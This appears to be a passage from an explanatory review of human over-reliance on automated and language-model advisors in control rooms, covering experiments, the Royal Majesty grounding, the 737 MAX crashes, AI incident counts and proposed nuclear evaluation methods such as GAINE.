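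The experiment also does not show whether the chat group's mistakes came from the assistant or from the managers. Both groups scored only about half the available points on the hardest task. Some managers in the chat group may have followed wrong answers, while others may have misunderstood right ones or asked the wrong questions. The researchers stored every message, so they could separate these cases by marking each of the assistant's replies as right or wrong. This would measure over-reliance among people who make such decisions for a living.

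### Plans for nuclear plants, and air traffic control

Researchers at Idaho National Laboratory and Old Dominion University are preparing to study trust among nuclear plant staff. Of the 41 papers in their 2025 review, 21 were about the trustworthiness of the technology, nine about its performance, six about perceived risk and five about the operator's skill. The review therefore gives the least coverage to risk and skill, the two topics that most distinguish a nuclear control room from an ordinary office.

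For the effect of skill on trust, Yamani and colleagues rely mainly on a meta-analysis of trust in AI by Kaplan and colleagues. It found that people trusted AI more if they understood it and were competent at their own task, and that age made no significant difference. Yamani and colleagues infer from this that operators with more experience of AI will be more likely to trust it. Higher trust is an improvement only where the advisor deserves it. Yamani and colleagues also suggest that people who know a plant well may be more alert to the risks when an answer contradicts their expectations, which could lower their trust in that answer.

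The team was working on two experiments at the time. One tests whether color-coding a chatbot's answers by confidence changes what people do, how much they trust the chatbot and where they look. The chatbot is part of VIPER, a program that helps engineers decide when equipment needs maintenance. The IBM experiment with color-coded answers did not measure whether the colors helped people find errors. If some of the chatbot's answers are wrong, eye tracking could help answer that question by showing whether people read the passages marked as doubtful.

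The other experiment compares university students with employees of the laboratory. The result would matter beyond language models, because much of the research on trust in automation uses students as participants. Laboratory employees are closer to plant operators than students are, though they may not be licensed to run a reactor. The team does not appear to have published results from either experiment by December 2026. It has also proposed using signal detection theory to analyse such data, but that proposal does not include a test of operators.

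Related work has focused on building and inspecting the tools. At the June 2025 American Nuclear Society meeting where Yamani and colleagues presented their review, other speakers described a plant operation interface based on a language model, and a "heuristic evaluation" of a maintenance chatbot. In a heuristic evaluation, specialists check a design against a list of principles, which can reveal a confusing screen but doesn't measure how often operators would accept a wrong answer.

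Research on air traffic control has also concentrated on the models. *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) had nine models act as controllers in realistic radio exchanges. The best model scored 0.31 on a 0-to-1 measure of how much its wording overlapped with a human controller's. Giving the models an example transcript brought eight of the nine closer to the human wording but did not improve their scores from an automated judge. According to the paper, the models often sounded like controllers without making the right decisions and should stay out of the control loop for now.

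A model like this would be hard to judge as an advisor. Controllers learn to recognize a competent colleague partly by how they speak on the radio, and a model given an example transcript picks up that way of speaking but not the competence. Lee and See's warning that people may put a computer in the wrong category applies here, but nobody seems to have tested it with controllers. Published trials of language-model advisors with grid or chemical-plant operators are also hard to find. The AI advisor in the formaldehyde-plant experiments was not a language model, and most of its users were students.

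### Wrong advice, checks and time

None of these experiments has all four features needed to measure over-reliance and find out whether checking declines. To measure over-reliance, an experiment needs some wrong advice, a way for people to discover that it is wrong, and a record of what they do. To find out whether checking declines, it also has to last long enough for people to get used to the advisor.

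| Participants | Was any advice wrong? | How could people check it? | How long did they use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots | Yes, by accident | Aircraft handbook | Two short flights |
| Gas-lift participants | Yes, by design | Their own expertise | One diagnosis |
| Pharmaceutical operators | Not by design | Their own expertise | Short maintenance tasks |
| Manufacturing managers | Not by design | No second tool | Three tasks in under half an hour |

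Only the cockpit simulation connects wrong advice with a harmful action, and it does so for two people. Both could have found the correct flap setting in the handbook during planning, so access to a reliable source was not enough to protect them. The gas-lift experiment had far more participants and deliberately included inaccurate answers, but it measured trust rather than action. An engineer who rates their trust in a diagnosis at six out of ten might still act on it, or send someone to check the well first.

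The managers had the least opportunity to check. The researchers told them to use only the tool they had been given. This made the comparison fair, but it meant that the chat group could not open the dashboard, as a real manager could. The chat group's greater willingness to rely on the assistant after a check suggests that having both tools would suit them, and Figliè and colleagues recommend combining the two. Testing this would require a third group with both tools, and some wrong chat answers that managers could catch by looking at the dashboard.

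Time is the hardest requirement to meet. Manzey and colleagues suspected that carelessness takes months or years to develop. *Trustworthy AI* (2025), a field study of British air traffic controllers, likewise describes trust as something people keep adjusting as they accumulate and share experience. A single session can show an operator's first impression and perhaps a reaction to one error, but not how the operator behaves after a hundred good answers.

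A rough calculation indicates how large a trial would need to be. Suppose an advisor gives wrong answers 2 percent of the time and each operator asks it ten questions a shift, so an operator gets a wrong answer about once every five shifts. Suppose also that operators accept 20 percent of wrong answers in the first half of the trial and 40 percent in the second. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting this rise, researchers would need about 80 wrong answers from each half. Twenty operators would receive those 160 wrong answers in about 40 shifts each, or roughly two to three months of work.

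A more accurate advisor would require a longer trial. If it were wrong only 0.5 percent of the time, the same 20 operators would need 160 shifts each. Researchers could plant extra errors to save time, but this would be safe only in a simulator, and few plants could spare their crews for weeks of simulator work. Researchers could instead log the advisor's ordinary mistakes at a working plant and how operators responded to each one, as long as somebody later established which answers had been wrong.

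## Accidents and systems in use

Unlike short experiments, accident reports and fieldwork cover people who have worked with a system for months or years. But investigators can rarely establish how much people trusted a system, and fieldworkers studying language-model advisors have so far recorded whether staff like the advisors but not whether staff catch their errors.

### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

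On 10 June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty, bound from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board, ran onto a shoal about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island. Its officers thought they were 17 miles away, in the shipping lanes. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's official report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the trouble began with a loose cable. No one was injured, but repairs and lost revenue cost about $7 million.

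About 52 minutes after departure, the GPS antenna cable came apart and the satellite signal failed. The GPS receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position, heading and speed. This method doesn't account for wind and current, which slowly pushed the ship west. The receiver marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's maker had not programmed the autopilot to check for that mark. For more than 30 hours, the map on the radar screen showed the ship on its planned route.

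The receiver chirped for one second and then displayed the letters "DR" and "SOL" on a small screen in the chart room, behind the main console. The officers copied their position from that screen every hour, so they must have looked at it about 33 times. They all testified that they had not seen the letters, although they knew what the letters meant. Bainbridge had warned that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are, and some of the Berlin students also opened the right readings without taking them in.

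Two of the officers' safeguards depended on the equipment they were meant to check. The hourly positions on the paper chart came from the GPS, so the chart always agreed with it. An alarm would sound if the GPS position differed by more than 200 meters from the autopilot's own dead reckoning. Once the GPS receiver was also using dead reckoning, both calculations relied on the same compass and speed sensor, so they agreed however far the ship drifted. The alarms at Buncefield had a similar weakness.

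An independent radio navigation system, Loran-C, showed the correct position at the site of the grounding. The chief officer testified that he had compared it with the GPS at 5 and 6 p.m. and found a difference of about one mile. This is hard to believe, because the ship drifted 17 miles in about 33 hours, and if the drift was steady, the difference at 5 p.m. should have been about 14 miles. The NTSB concluded that the officers were not deliberately cross-checking the two systems.

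The officers also explained away what they saw outside. The chief officer found a buoy on the radar where he expected the first buoy of the shipping lanes. It was probably a different buoy, which marked a wreck, but he could not see it in the sun's glare and took the GPS position as confirmation that it was the one he expected. The second officer, who had the next watch, did nothing when lookouts reported unfamiliar red lights. He never found the second buoy but told the captain he had seen it, because he had "checked the GPS and was on track". When a lookout later reported blue and white water ahead, he again did nothing.

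The NTSB named the officers' over-reliance as part of the probable cause, along with poor training, poor design and the second officer's failure to act. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1997), a letter to the cruise line, noted that the autopilot's maker offered classroom and simulator training, which the ship's owner had not bought. The second officer had learned by reading manuals, watching colleagues and using the equipment under supervision in routine conditions. He probably had very little practice with failures, like the Berlin students who saw only correct diagnoses before the wrong one.

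### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX crashes are a different kind of case, because pilots cannot over-rely on software they do not know about. That software, MCAS, could push the aircraft's nose down. Lion Air flight 610 crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in March 2019, killing 157. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, blames faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness by its managers and weak oversight by the Federal Aviation Administration.

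Boeing chose not to draw attention to MCAS. According to Skraaning and colleagues, the company considered a warning light for an MCAS failure but later combined it with another system's failure indicator. Minutes of a Boeing meeting record a warning that emphasizing MCAS as a new function might lead to more certification work and training. Parasuraman and Riley's term "abuse", for automating a function without regard for its effect on the operator's work, fits this case better than "misuse".

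The Indonesian accident report on flight 610, quoted in The Independent, found that the lack of information about MCAS in manuals and training made it difficult for the crew to diagnose the problem. The crew also had to deal with several warnings at once, including warnings that the two pilots' airspeed and altitude displays disagreed, because a sensor that mechanics had fitted the day before was wrong by 21 degrees. The pilots began the checklist for unreliable airspeed and never identified the fault that was pushing the nose down.

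A different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same faulty sensor the previous evening and landed safely. With help from a third pilot travelling in the cockpit, they stopped MCAS by switching off the motor that moves the horizontal tail. Neither crew had been trained on MCAS. Hiding the system made survival depend more on somebody thinking of the right switch, though the first crew's landing shows that it did not make a crash inevitable. After landing, the first crew did not report using the switch, which would have been a useful clue for the next crew.

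Telling pilots about MCAS was not enough to prevent a second crash. By some accounts, Boeing informed them about it only after the Lion Air crash, and the Ethiopian crash followed less than five months later. A pilot who has read that a function exists may still not recognize it among several alarms. Boeing later changed the software so that MCAS would act only if both sensors agreed, would act only once in response to a false reading, and could always be overridden with the control column. It updated manuals and training at the same time, so we cannot tell from later safe flights how much the better information contributed.

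### What hindsight cannot prove about trust

Investigators can reconstruct what people did much better than what they believed. The NTSB wrote that the Royal Majesty's officers "may have believed" they no longer needed a second source of position, because the GPS had been reliable for three and a half years. They may also have failed to check the GPS against another source out of habit, or because nobody had trained them to do so. The second officer explained his actions after the grounding, when he had a reason to blame the equipment. Reliance alone does not prove trust, since the staff at Buncefield had relied on gauges they distrusted.

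It is also easier to determine what a machine would have done under different conditions than what a person would have done. Somebody had set the Royal Majesty's depth alarm to zero, which effectively turned it off. At the usual setting of 3 meters, it would have sounded several times, perhaps as early as 40 minutes before the grounding. The NTSB concluded that this would have alerted the second officer in time. But he had already ignored the lookouts' reports of strange lights, so he might have ignored the alarm too.

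Accident reports cannot show how common over-reliance is, because nobody investigates voyages on which officers skip a check and arrive safely. Still, a rough calculation suggests that comparing the GPS with Loran-C every hour would have been worthwhile. At one minute each, the comparisons would have taken at most about 510 hours over three and a half years. If they had prevented only this grounding, they would have saved about $14,000 per hour of work. That is too high as a general estimate, because it comes from the one ship that ran aground. The maker had sold 14 such navigation systems to owners of passenger ships. If all 14 ships had made the comparisons and only one had needed them, the saving would still have been about $1,000 per hour, not counting the danger to passengers.

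Most accidents also have several causes, any of which might have been decisive. Molloy (2019), in *Lion Air Flight 610*, reports that Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors for that crash. An investigator can show that hidden automation or an unchecked display contributed to an accident, but not how much.

### Counting over-reliance in AI incidents

A large collection of cases might show how common over-reliance is, which a single accident cannot. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, used the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI systems. Three language models classified 1,339 incidents, based on their titles and descriptions, by whether people had relied on an AI system without adequate checking. All three flagged 147 incidents, or 11 percent. These involve AI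 systems of every kind, not only language models. The yearly number has risen as AI has spread, and over-reliance has remained a persistent part of the total.

The labels are not accurate enough for the figure of 147 to be reliable. One of the researchers labeled 100 incidents by hand, without seeing the models' answers, and agreed with the models on 78. The published error rates imply that the models labeled 37 of the 100 as over-reliance and that the researcher agreed on 26 of those. The researcher also found 11 cases of over-reliance among the 63 incidents that the models had rejected.

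If these rates held for the whole database, about 100 of the 147 incidents would be real cases and the models would have missed about 210 others. The total would be about 310, about twice the published count. Because the sample of rejected incidents is small, the true total could plausibly be between about 220 and 440. The correction is also uncertain because Ibrahim and colleagues write that they drew 50 incidents from each group, which does not match the 37 and 63. They consider the labels good enough to describe trends but not to support stronger claims about numbers.

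More accurate labels would solve only part of the problem. The models were told to decide whether people "trusted AI systems too much", usually from a short description written after something had gone wrong. Even with testimony, ship's records and a public hearing, the NTSB wrote only "may have believed". The database also does not record how often people used AI systems without harm, so the count cannot give a rate of over-reliance per use.

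### Advisors in control rooms

The grid operator MISO, which manages electricity transmission across 15 US states and the Canadian province of Manitoba, has built a language-model assistant for its control room. As Parran, in *Building Trust in LLMs*, explains, new operators take a long time to master the procedures, and experienced ones take their knowledge with them when they leave. The assistant searches operating guides and procedures and is meant to answer questions as a veteran operator would. Parran, who works in MISO's research and development group, lists five measures under the heading "Measuring Trust":

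- Answer correctness is whether the facts in the answer are true.
- Faithfulness is whether the cited passages support the answer.
- Answer relevancy is how directly the answer addresses the question.
- Context precision is the share of retrieved passages that are useful for the answer.
- Context recall is the share of the necessary facts that the retrieved passages contain.

All five measure the assistant rather than the operators' trust. They are still useful, because judging whether trust is well placed requires knowing how good the answers are. But good scores on some of them can hide a serious error. Suppose a procedure has five steps and the search finds passages with only four of them. Context recall is then 0.8. If the assistant lists the four steps and cites its sources correctly, its faithfulness score is perfect, and an operator who opens the citations will find nothing wrong.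 To measure reliance, MISO would have to record what operators do with such an answer.

Parran gives no scores, so it is unclear how well the assistant performs. His lessons are to involve users deeply, have a suitable environment for developing AI, and manage expectations. Operators' own questions are essential for realistic tests, partly because people word the same question differently. The project also needed support from legal, risk and compliance staff, and had to deal with concerns about security and confidential data.

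There is even less evidence about other energy control rooms. *Human-AI collaboration in Safety-critical Operational Decision-making* (2026), a master's thesis from Aalborg University, is based on interviews with two people who work in the energy sector, in Denmark and Germany, and one AI security researcher. It concludes that trust in an advisor starts to form before the advisor is in use, that failed introductions are mainly a governance problem, and that organizations must plan for operators losing skills. The thesis presents these findings as exploratory. They suggest what to look for in other control rooms, but two practitioners are too few to show how common a problem is.

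### Six months in a security operations center

The most detailed account of language-model tools in daily use comes from a security operations center, where analysts watch a company's computer systems for attacks. The work resembles a plant operator's in that analysts handle a stream of alarms, many of them false, under time pressure. Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, in *Non-Disruptive Disruption*, describe how two graduate students joined such a center for six months in 2025. They spent the first month observing, mostly through video meetings and shared screens, and then worked as analysts themselves. With the staff, they built three tools:

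- One tool summarizes an incident and suggests its root cause.
- Another finds computers whose monitoring software has stopped reporting, and drafts an email to the owner.
- A third helps analysts write searches in the query language of the center's security software.

The third tool came from the students' own work on alerts. When analysts could not write a suitable search in time, they had to ask the affected employees what had happened and wait for a reply. The tool drew on documents that analysts and students wrote together. Writing them disrupted the analysts' work, because much of what they knew had never been written down. It became a priority only when the center's director made it one.

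At first, the analysts trusted the students because a respected colleague vouched for them. Mentioning this colleague's name in an email was often enough to get a request approved. Later, analysts contacted the students directly. The colleague's early influence fits the idea in the Aalborg thesis that trust begins to form before people use a tool. Early trust may therefore reflect who introduced the tool more than how accurate it is.

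A month after the students left, two of three analysts said the tools were still in use. One said that staff used them when needed and learned from them. Hahn and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the analysts did not depend on the tools, but it is weak evidence, since dependent analysts might say the same. The researchers had also helped build the tools they evaluated. They did not measure how often the tools were wrong or how often analysts noticed, and they leave the effects on skill and judgment to future research.

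The email tool deserves particular attention in such research because analysts only have to review and approve its drafts. If the drafts are nearly always right, analysts may approve them with less and less care. A record of edits and rejections would help show whether this happens.

Hahn and colleagues also cite two studies with different results. Singh and colleagues followed 45 analysts for ten months and found that they used GPT-4 mainly to interpret commands and data, not to make final decisions. This may limit the harm from a wrong answer, but analysts can still make the wrong decision if the model leads them to misunderstand a command. Nyre-Yu and colleagues studied an AI tool that explained its output. Analysts hardly used the tool, and it did not make them more accurate.

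### How nuclear bodies propose to test advisors

In *Generative Artificial Intelligence Nuclear Evaluation (GAINE)* (July 2026), Boring, Spielman and colleagues at Idaho National Laboratory propose a way to choose tests for language models in nuclear plants. They divide a system's life into four phases: preparing its data, developing the model, deploying it and monitoring it. In each phase, evaluators can ask whether developers built the system correctly (verification), whether it does its job (validation) and how it compares with other versions or systems (benchmarking). Each question has an automatic test and a test with people, which makes 24 kinds of evaluation across the four phases. The table shows the six for deployment.

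| Question | Automatic test | Test with people |
|---|---|---|
| Did developers build it correctly? | Check that it conforms to requirements | Experts review whether it is ready for operation |
| Does it do its job? | Test whether it is ready for deployment | Users try it in their normal work |
| How does it compare? | Run a benchmark in a realistic workflow | People use different versions in a comparative study |

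A plant would not need all 24 for every system. The effort should match the risk, so a small update to a proven model might need only a few tests. But any update can introduce new errors, so a plant should be careful about which updates it calls small.

Boring and colleagues want people to take part in testing wherever the result depends on expert judgment, safety or user acceptance. When there is no objective measure, they say, experts should judge whether answers are right and complete, and look for plausible answers that hide the model's lack of knowledge. People should also take part when a model fails only in certain situations, when plant staff want to use it for a new purpose, or when it takes over a task people used to do. The laboratory's work on a small language model for nuclear documents supports this, because the automatic scores did not always agree with the results from human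 users.

In much of this testing "with people", experts grade the model's answers. An expert grader knows that some answers may be wrong and has time to look for errors, while an operator in an upset may have neither advantage. A plant therefore also needs to test operators using the advisor on realistic tasks, with some wrong answers among the right ones. GAINE provides for such tests but does not yet specify methods, pass marks or numbers of participants. The number of participants matters because, even if 20 operators each received one wrong answer and all rejected it, the true acceptance rate for wrong answers could plausibly be as high as 14 percent.

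As of December 2026, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) does not appear to have published a position on language-model advisors in plant operations. Its 2026 conference included a session on the subject, called *Me, Myself, and AI*. The speakers included an NRC human factors psychologist, the chief scientist of the Halden project and an engineer from the reactor maker Westinghouse. The session description lists safety and human oversight as discussion topics but sets no requirements.

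The Commission does have a general guide for reviewing how people work with control-room equipment, NUREG-0711. It covers planning, design, verification and validation, and operation, but according to Boring and colleagues it concentrates on one large test of the complete system near the end of development. Such a test with licensed crews would be a good place to include wrong advice. It would be less reliable as a one-time approval for a language model, because the model, its documents and the crew's habits can change afterwards. GAINE therefore adds regular audits of how people use the system, which a plant could use to see whether operators still check the advisor's answers after a year.
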